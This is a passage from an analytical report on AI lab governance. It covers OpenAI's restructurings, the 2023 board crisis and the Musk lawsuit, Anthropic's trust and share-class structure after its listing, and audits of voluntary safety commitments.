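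Quoted alone, Musk's email reads like a donor defending a charity, but alongside the message he was answering, it reads more like someone giving up on a for-profit company because he couldn't control it. Gonzalez Rogers noted evidence for both views. She wrote in 2026 that Musk had insisted OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but in 2025 she had pointed to evidence that he considered turning it into a for-profit company himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

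In early 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would serve "as its cash cow". He argued that only Tesla could hope to rival Google. The others refused, and he left the board on 20 February, publicly citing a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work. He kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's private notes, in which fear of Google is only one of several motives. Brockman wanted to get away from Musk, and he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that they couldn't say they were committed, because if they became a benefit corporation three months later "then it was a lie".

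Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes could be read to suggest an intent to deceive. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to Musk, so she did not find that Brockman lied. OpenAI also waited 16 months rather than three, and kept the for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Still, Brockman's private notes are better evidence of motive than anything OpenAI published, because he wasn't writing them for an audience.

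### How the capped-profit company came about

The founders thought they needed billions of dollars to keep up with Google, and donors weren't going to give that much. Investors might, if they could make a profit, and staff whom Google was also trying to hire would want shares. So in March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a capped-profit subsidiary that limited returns for both investors and employees.

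Competition explains why OpenAI needed outside capital, but not who received the shares or how high OpenAI set the caps. Brockman's notes suggest that personal gain also mattered in those decisions.

An OpenAI witness testified that the company's profit cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would get its share of the remaining profits only after that. Microsoft's terms, as FindLaw reproduces them, were less generous than the cap of 100 times its investment that Ebrahim reported. OpenAI had announced that cap for its first round of investors.

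| Year | Microsoft invested | Ceiling on its return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The 2023 cap was set to rise 20% a year, doubling in less than four years, so it would have limited Microsoft only if the value of its stake grew even faster. OpenAI abolished the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

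OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the new company. That left the nonprofit's right to control the business as its main protection. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Altman shared plans with Microsoft that would have ended that control. One stated aim was to reduce "private benefit risk", the risk of breaking the tax rule that a charity mustn't be run for private gain. OpenAI was thus considering an end to nonprofit control more than two years before investors made their 2024 funding depend on a restructuring, though those investors may have sped up the change.

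In March 2018, when Altman described plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its staff could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### The board that removed Altman

The nonprofit's board, which controlled the business, dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Its six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four could remove the chief executive, and investors had no vote. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

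Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard about Altman's removal only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that day. Over the weekend the board approached Anthropic about a merger in which Dario Amodei would lead the combined company, but he declined. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the removal.

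The employees had money at stake because investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a valuation of $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's value at the start of the year. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. He was back by Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman agreed to an outside investigation and didn't get his board seat back until March 2024.

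Toner gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic.

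Sutskever testified in Musk's case in October 2025. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the technology chief, and he hadn't checked all of it with the people involved. He said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, that the process was rushed, and that the board was inexperienced. He also said he had been unhappy about the idea of merging with Anthropic, while other directors were more supportive. When he testified, he ran a rival lab and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, so he had incentives both to damage the company and to protect it.

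Altman wrote in January 2025 that the whole event was "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He had said earlier that he should have handled his dispute with a former director more gracefully.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety, the pace of development or finances. This doesn't necessarily contradict Toner's account, because she complained about what Altman told the board, including about safety. OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

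One explanation for the board's defeat is that it handled the removal badly. It had no successor whom the staff supported and hadn't prepared Microsoft for the change. It also wouldn't give employees specific reasons, so those who might have sided with the board had almost no basis for doing so.

The other explanation is commercial dependence. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and had a license to its technology, so it could have hired the staff and continued much the same work. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft could therefore threaten to leave the board with a company that had no staff, even though it had no vote, and a better-prepared board would have faced the same threat.

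Dependence better explains why the board had to give in, while bad handling better explains why nearly all the staff opposed it within three days. A charity with its own computers and no share sale might well have survived a clumsy dismissal. The directors could legally have held out, but they didn't want to destroy the company, even though Toner, according to Sutskever's testimony, told executives that its destruction could be consistent with the mission.

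Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers rejected their account in the same magazine, citing WilmerHale's findings. The episode is strong evidence that the board's power was limited, but it didn't test a specific safety promise, because the directors weren't trying to enforce one. Nobody is known to have cited the charter's stop-and-assist clause during the merger talks, although a merger would have ended the competition between two leading labs.

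### Musk's claims and the question of who may sue

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. OpenAI (2026) counted 26 claims in the original version, four of which were set for trial against it. The central claim was that Musk's donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money for a particular purpose, and that OpenAI broke this trust by becoming a closed, profit-seeking business.

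Musk had no written contract. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked why someone would invest tens of millions of dollars without one, his lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 she called the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. But she wrote that if there was a trust, the balance of equities would "certainly tip" toward Musk (Fortune, 2025), and she offered an early trial.

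OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk lacked standing, or the legal right to bring the case. Traditionally, only the state attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, and the attorney general had declined to join Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI added that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to recommend where it goes.

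Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She relied partly on an earlier case in which a donor who had funded a professorship at UCLA was allowed to sue when the university didn't fill it properly. She reasoned that Musk could likewise sue as the person who created the alleged trust, and that donating through an intermediary didn't change this. However, she dismissed claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf.

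If higher courts agree with her, donors to an AI charity could enforce its obligations alongside the attorney general. They would still have to prove that they gave for a specific purpose, because a gift for a charity's general use doesn't create a trust. Musk said he gave on the condition that OpenAI stay open source and remain a nonprofit. The 2016 email to which he replied "Yup" makes the open-source condition harder to believe. Donors who want to be able to enforce such conditions would do much better to put them in writing.

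Twelve former OpenAI employees also asked to be heard, in a brief that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed in April 2025. They said OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and had used nonprofit control to recruit people like them. Staff who accept a job because of a promise rely on it much as donors do. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company after they left. Altman had said in 2024 that he was embarrassed by those agreements and hadn't known OpenAI could take back the shares of departing staff who refused to sign. The brief supports one side's argument, and the former employees weren't cross-examined on it at that stage.

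### The trial and the executives' other interests

The trial began with jury selection on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. A Bloomberg Law column, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), found no conclusive evidence in the first two weeks, and Gonzalez Rogers said the case depended on whom the jurors believed. Altman testified that Musk had wanted complete control of the company, according to Fox 29's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI*. Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

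The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers said the company restructured because it needed to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. This is consistent with what the founders wrote in 2015 and 2017, long before anyone expected a lawsuit. The argument was also convenient for OpenAI, because the competing explanation in court was that its leaders had wanted to get rich.

Musk had his own obvious interests. He founded xAI in 2023 and offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI in February 2025. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked jurors why Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit company if he believed an open-source nonprofit had to develop AGI. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had started as a benefit corporation but dropped that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued. Musk conceded on the witness stand that xAI had "partly" used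 OpenAI's models to train its own.

The jury also heard from Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk's companies, has children with him and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Their relationship was private until 2022. It gave Musk a possible source of information about OpenAI, which mattered for deciding when he should have known what the company was doing.

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, though he later said he'd once had a small indirect stake through an investment fund. In June 2024, the Wall Street Journal valued his other investments at $2.8 billion or more and found that several of the companies did business with OpenAI, including Reddit, which licenses its data to OpenAI, and the fusion company Helion, which was discussing selling it electricity. Wired had reported in 2023 that OpenAI signed a letter of intent in 2019 to spend $51 million on chips from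 Rain, a startup in which Altman had invested.

OpenAI said its independent directors managed these conflicts and that Altman had no financial interest in the startup fund he formally owned. It transferred the fund to someone else in 2024. Outside investments give a chief executive a reason to want OpenAI to grow and buy more, even if he owns none of it, but they don't show that he made any particular decision for that reason. Brockman's notes are more direct evidence, though they are about his wealth in 2017, not any later decision.

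### A verdict about dates

The jury considered only two claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that one ought to give back). On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously decided, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

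Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he did not understand the full extent of the change until 2023. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

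Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late. They therefore never reached most of the issues the two sides had argued.

| Question | Musk's position | OpenAI's position | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a donor sue? | Yes, to enforce the purpose of his gift | No, and he gave partly through other funds | Yes (January 2026) |
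| Did the donations create a trust? | Yes, with two conditions | No, they came without strings | Undecided |
| Did OpenAI betray its mission? | Yes, its leaders "stole a charity" | No | Undecided |
| Did Altman and Brockman deceive him in 2017–2018? | Yes | No, and he didn't rely on what they said | Undecided |
| Did he sue in time? | Yes, he found out in 2023 | No, he knew or should have known much earlier | No (May 2026) |

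The jurors also didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break a trust, or whether Musk had forfeited his claim by hiring away OpenAI's staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said in The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* that the jury had confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

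The time limit makes a lab's promise harder to enforce when the lab changes gradually, as OpenAI did over several years, announcing many of the steps. A donor who sues after the first step has little harm to show, but may lose the right to sue by waiting to see how serious the change becomes. In 2019 OpenAI was a research group with a capped-profit subsidiary, and few people would have sued over that change.

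Musk got none of what he had asked for. His demands included Altman's removal, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, and damages that The Decoder put at $134 billion and The Free Press Journal at $150 billion. He had said before the trial that any damages should go to OpenAI's charity. He promised to appeal, though Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be hard to win, according to Fortune (2026).

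As of August 2026, Musk hadn't been able to start that appeal. The rest of his case was still open, so he needed the judge to issue a separate final judgment on the charity claims, and Mondaq reports that she hadn't. xAI's appeal concerns a different lawsuit, in which it accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A judge dismissed that case in June because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced one of its engineers to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

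Musk's remaining claims are mostly about competition law. He and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing competitors. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. According to MLex (2026), his mandate covers every claim without a final judgment. In August that still included the charity claims, so a settlement could end the case before any court decides whether OpenAI broke its founding promise.

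## Whether legal structures can hold a lab to its mission

Musk had no written contract with OpenAI, so he had to argue that his donations had created a trust. A legal structure can avoid that problem by specifying in advance who may stop a lab and who may sue it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built their structures around a public benefit corporation (PBC).

### What Delaware requires of a PBC

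Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' interests, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but it doesn't rank the three. If the directors informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, a court will accept their decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. A board that studied test results for a month and then released a model that half its safety staff opposed would almost certainly win in court. It would also win if it held the model back and lost $1 billion in sales. The law therefore allows a board to put safety ahead of sales but doesn't require it to.

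Members of the public can't sue the directors of a public benefit corporation over how they balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, because the directors owe the public no duty to promote that benefit. Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares can sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

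Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made it much easier to sue the company. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion, while $2 million bought about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price. The listing made thousands of employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. Two or three of them could now bring a case together. They would still have trouble winning it, and an investor could use the same right to argue that Anthropic is too cautious.

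When Anthropic set up its trust in 2023, it acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them answer to the public.

A PBC can also give up that status if its board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, unless its certificate of incorporation sets a stricter requirement. Delaware required a two-thirds vote until 2020.

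### How xAI dropped its status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which meant the state's attorney general could enforce its mission, a safeguard that Delaware PBCs lack. But xAI had given up that status by May 2024, so the attorney general could no longer enforce the mission. The public learned of the change only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it.

xAI's commitment counts as lapsed under the definitions used for other promises, because the company ended it quietly. Musk controlled xAI, and nobody independent of him had to agree to end it.

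It isn't clear why xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). The company raised $6 billion that same month, so investors may have preferred an ordinary corporation, but there is no public evidence that they asked for one. Anthropic has raised far more as a PBC, so the status doesn't prevent a lab from raising money.

### OpenAI's attempt to end nonprofit control

OpenAI found it much harder to change its structure, because its business belonged to a charity. On 27 December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run its own operations. The nonprofit would have received shares and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would have lost control of the company. OpenAI said that investors providing capital at this scale needed conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness".

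The opponents of OpenAI's conversion had different motives. Meta, a competitor, had already asked California's attorney general to stop it, and Musk was trying to stop it in court. Dozens of California charities worried that the nonprofit would get too little for what it was giving up. Not For Private Gain, whose April 2025 open letter was signed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among others, argued that the nonprofit's control was itself a safeguard that grant money couldn't replace.

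On 5 May 2025 OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the nonprofit would keep control, and that OpenAI had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had more leverage than any other opponent because they could go to court to protect a charity's assets, and OpenAI could hardly complete a restructuring that investors were waiting for while either of them objected.

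Investors funded OpenAI even though they did not get the simpler company they had asked for. SoftBank, which had made part of its funding conditional on the restructuring, completed its investment that December. Investors did get the caps on their profits removed. In effect, the nonprofit kept control of OpenAI but gave up its claim to all profits above the caps.

### What the attorneys general obtained

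OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%.

The Foundation controls the company through its power to appoint and remove directors, not through the size of its stake. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission. This rule goes well beyond what Delaware law requires of an ordinary PBC, whose directors must always weigh shareholders' interests too.

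The agreement also leaves the Safety and Security Committee inside the Foundation. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit it. Its chair can't be a director of the company but may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

Delaware and California both get advance notice of some changes at OpenAI, which also agreed to meetings with the California attorney general's office. Without notice and information, an attorney general might learn of a change only after it was hard to reverse, as may have happened in Nevada with xAI.

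The committee's power is harder to assess because its proceedings are confidential. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had reduced the risks, but he wouldn't say whether the committee had ever done so. Three of the committee's four members at the time also sat on the company's board.

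### The first year

*OpenAI Report Card* lists nine of the Foundation's 11 directors as also sitting on the company's board. This overlap is compatible with OpenAI's position that the nonprofit controls the company. The terms Delaware published required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who weren't on the company's board, including the committee's chair. OpenAI has met this requirement with the minimum of two.

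One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors know what the company is doing because they also direct it, whereas the independent board at Ben & Jerry's depended on Unilever for information.

But suppose the Safety and Security Committee blocks a model that the company's board badly wants to release. The Foundation's board can change who sits on the committee, and most of its members would have just voted for the release as directors of the company. To support the committee, they would have to go against their own vote. The two Foundation directors who aren't on the company's board could object, but the other nine could outvote them.

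The Foundation also has more money at stake than a typical watchdog. If a delay cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $13 billion, based on their October 2025 value. Its directors wouldn't lose that money personally, but they have promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society from the risks of AI. A director could sincerely believe that a more valuable company serves the mission better because it pays for more grants. The rule against considering shareholders' finances applies to the company's directors, and it might not stop someone from making this argument at a Foundation meeting.

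The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court and own no shares in it, which makes them its most independent enforcers. But they are elected, and their successors may be less interested in AI. The more immediate danger is that OpenAI asks them to relax the terms, which Fried told Fortune (2026) could happen if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. If they agreed, the promise would count as rewritten, and the public would probably have no way to object.

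### Who elects whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed the day at $97.17, according to Gulf News. That price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The banks that ran the sale can buy more shares, which would bring the total raised from $81.3 billion to about $93.5 billion.

The public bought a little over 5% of Anthropic at the offering price. Those shares belong to one of five classes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and the cover of Anthropic's registration statement describe the classes as follows.

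| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
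| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%. Amazon's stake exceeds the 12% cap that other accounts give, so the cap may count shares differently. Class N shares keep such partners from voting for directors, but the shares gain votes if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

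Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), before the listing holders of common shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust was entitled to elect the other four directors. The trust still elects four, but the general vote now decides the other three. The founders have 50.1% of that vote, so they now decide who fills the seat that investors used to control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) confirms that the trust and the founders can together elect every director.

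Each remaining founder has one vote in the founders' company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide how to cast the 50.1%. If no majority agrees, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes.

Anthropic can't dilute the founders' 50.1% by issuing more stock. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their own stock, and Lichtenberg points out that a founder would keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98%. Founders who have given away most of their shares have less reason to rush a release to protect the share price, but they would also lose less money than other shareholders if they ran the company badly.

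Investors are used to founders keeping control. According to Ritter's data, cited by Lichtenberg, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Technology companies with several classes have also done better over their first three years than similar stocks. But investors usually expect founders to want growth, so their willingness to buy such shares doesn't show that they would accept someone whose job is to slow the company down.

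### The trust's majority

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. On 14 April 2026 it announced that the trust had reached that majority by appointing Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

One reason for doubt is that the trust's board majority lasted about a month. Another director in one of the trust's seats, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and as of 7 October the trust hadn't replaced him, according to loops. That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so his side would have won any vote that split the board that way. The trustees gave up their advantage themselves, because they could have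 filled the seat at any time.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. One of the five seats was empty in October. The other four were held by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trust's three directors were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". These people may judge a risk well once someone explains it, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff for the explanation.

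### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time, because the company would need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

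Critics thought this might make the trust useless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders didn't know how large a supermajority the company required. If the figure was low, a few large investors might have been able to reach it.

Shortly before the listing, outsiders still couldn't check the terms on which shareholders could override Anthropic's trust. The company's certificate of incorporation contained no such override, and it allowed the trust's special shares to become ordinary ones only if the trust agreed. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published by 7 October.

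If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, then since the listing the trust has needed the support of either the founders or the staff, both of whom own a lot of stock. Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares, and public shareholders can't outvote the founders. Employees might be a better check than investors because many joined Anthropic for its mission. But OpenAI's staff also believed in a mission, and nearly all of them sided with Altman against the board in 2023.

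Another weakness is who can enforce the trust's purpose. According to the lawyers, the company and groups of large, long-term shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. So if the trustees stopped caring about humanity's long-term benefit, the people entitled to complain would be the ones the trustees are supposed to keep in check.

### If the trust wants a delay and the founders don't

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The trustees want three more months of testing, but all seven founders want to release it next week.

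The trustees can't order a delay directly, because the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI. They could refuse to approve a Risk Report that relied heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway. Otherwise they have to work through the board.

If the trust has filled its four seats and all four directors favour a delay, they win by four votes to three. The board can then instruct Amodei to wait, and replace him if he refuses. The trust itself can't dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

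The four directors the trust elects don't have to follow its wishes, and if one of them sides with the founders, the trust loses four to three. The trust can replace that director, but it would need to find a suitable candidate within a week. If the trust has left one of its seats empty, the vote is three to three, and Amodei breaks the tie in favour of release, assuming the tie-breaking rule from before the listing still applies.

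The trust probably couldn't sue either. It would need shares worth $2 million to claim that the directors had failed to balance the interests, and its one Class T share has no economic rights. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of its company, so it would meet this requirement.

If the trust wins the board vote, the founders can't use their 50.1% to remove its directors. They could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust, or threaten to resign and take staff with them. That threat defeated OpenAI's board within five days. Anthropic's trustees would be in a somewhat better position, because staff are less likely to revolt over a three-month delay than over the loss of their chief executive.

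If the founders want to delay a release and the trustees don't, the founders can keep testing because they run the company. To end the delay, the trust's directors would have to order the founders to release a model the founders considered unsafe, which is hard to imagine. The structure therefore gives Anthropic two chances to refuse a release, one through the founders and one through the trustees. The second adds protection only if the trustees are willing to disagree with the founders, and nobody outside Anthropic is known to have seen them do so.

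### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 days in a row. If exactly three remain, two of them would still control 50.1% of the general vote.

After that, Class A shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once commonly used such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to wait for several elections to replace most of the board. At Anthropic, even someone who bought every Class A share couldn't elect a majority of the board while the trust keeps its power, which has no expiry date.

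Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone not bound by its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic would then have roughly the protection of an ordinary PBC, which it considered inadequate in 2023.

To drop its PBC status, Anthropic would normally need its board to propose the change and its shareholders to approve it. Today that takes the consent of both the founders and the directors chosen by the trust. xAI had a similar legal status, but needed only the consent of people Musk controlled to drop it.

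### The three structures compared

Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet's board can delay a Gemini model if it thinks the delay is good for the business in the long run, and courts rarely question such judgments. But no one can require the board to put safety ahead of profit, and Alphabet has no separate body set up for that purpose.

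| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a release for safety | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee; the company's board | The board, of which the trust elects a majority | Alphabet's management and board |
| Who can replace the blocker | The Foundation's board, most of whose members also direct the company | The trust, for its own directors; by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust | Page and Brin, through their votes |
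| Who can sue over the mission | The two attorneys general; the Foundation and other holders of at least 2%; perhaps donors | Holders of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less | Nobody; shareholders can sue only over their own interests |

OpenAI has the best outside enforcers, because the attorneys general can act without owning shares. The trustees who can block decisions at Anthropic are more independent than their counterparts at OpenAI, because they have no financial stake and don't run the company. A lab could have both protections, since Delaware law wouldn't stop Anthropic from signing an agreement like OpenAI's with a state, or OpenAI from filling the Foundation's board with outsiders.

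### Whether any of it changes what labs do

Lévesque studied that question for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies. The institute published her study on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. She compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with one another, and OpenAI with its earlier forms. She examines each structure, what the companies did under it, and how someone might enforce their missions. She concludes that the companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

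Legal structure can limit what a lab does under commercial pressure. In 2024 OpenAI and its investors both wanted to free the company from nonprofit control. They failed because the assets belonged to a charity and two attorneys general could object. OpenAI's restructuring took ten months and 20 concessions, while xAI, whose owner also wanted a simpler structure, changed its legal status without any visible resistance. The companies differed in other ways, and xAI was much less famous, but the attorneys general could intervene at OpenAI only because of its legal form.

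OpenAI's investors got their uncapped profits, however, but failed to change who controls the company. Lévesque asks whether structure affects what companies do, and the Foundation's continued control doesn't prove that OpenAI has released any model later or more carefully as a result. Her claim holds in this case if it is about conduct and money, but not if it is about control.

Some of the evidence against her claim would not be public. If Kolter's committee made OpenAI delay a release by a month for better safeguards, the public would see only the release date and might never learn that the committee had opposed an earlier one. A method that relies on public conduct will miss such cases and make the structures look weaker than they are. It would also miss cases in which a committee raised concerns and then gave in.

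Her comparison also includes only labs that stayed near the frontier. A lab with a structure so strict that investors refused to fund it would have fallen behind and been left out of the comparison. This may be one reason all the leading labs favour financial interests. If so, a strict legal structure could work as intended and still have no effect on the most advanced models, because a different company would be building them.

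Safety grades allow a rough comparison across more labs. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The two labs with special structures came first, but Google DeepMind, which has none, was much closer to them than to xAI or Meta. The grades are also partly based on governance itself, so a lab can score higher for having a trust or a controlling nonprofit even if that body has never changed a decision.

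## What labs did when keeping a promise was costly

Outsiders have tried to score AI companies on their promises in several ways, including safety grades. An auditor can easily check whether a company published a document, but the durability of a promise depends on whether the company ever gave something up to keep its word, which is much harder to find out.

### Audits of the White House and Seoul promises

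In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting them against theft and labeling AI-made images. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed about 76% of the time and settled the rest with their co-authors.

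The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract puts the average for that commitment at 17%, but the results section puts it at 22.9%. The average is 17% if Palantir gets zero, as the text states, and 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks, as in the table of scores.

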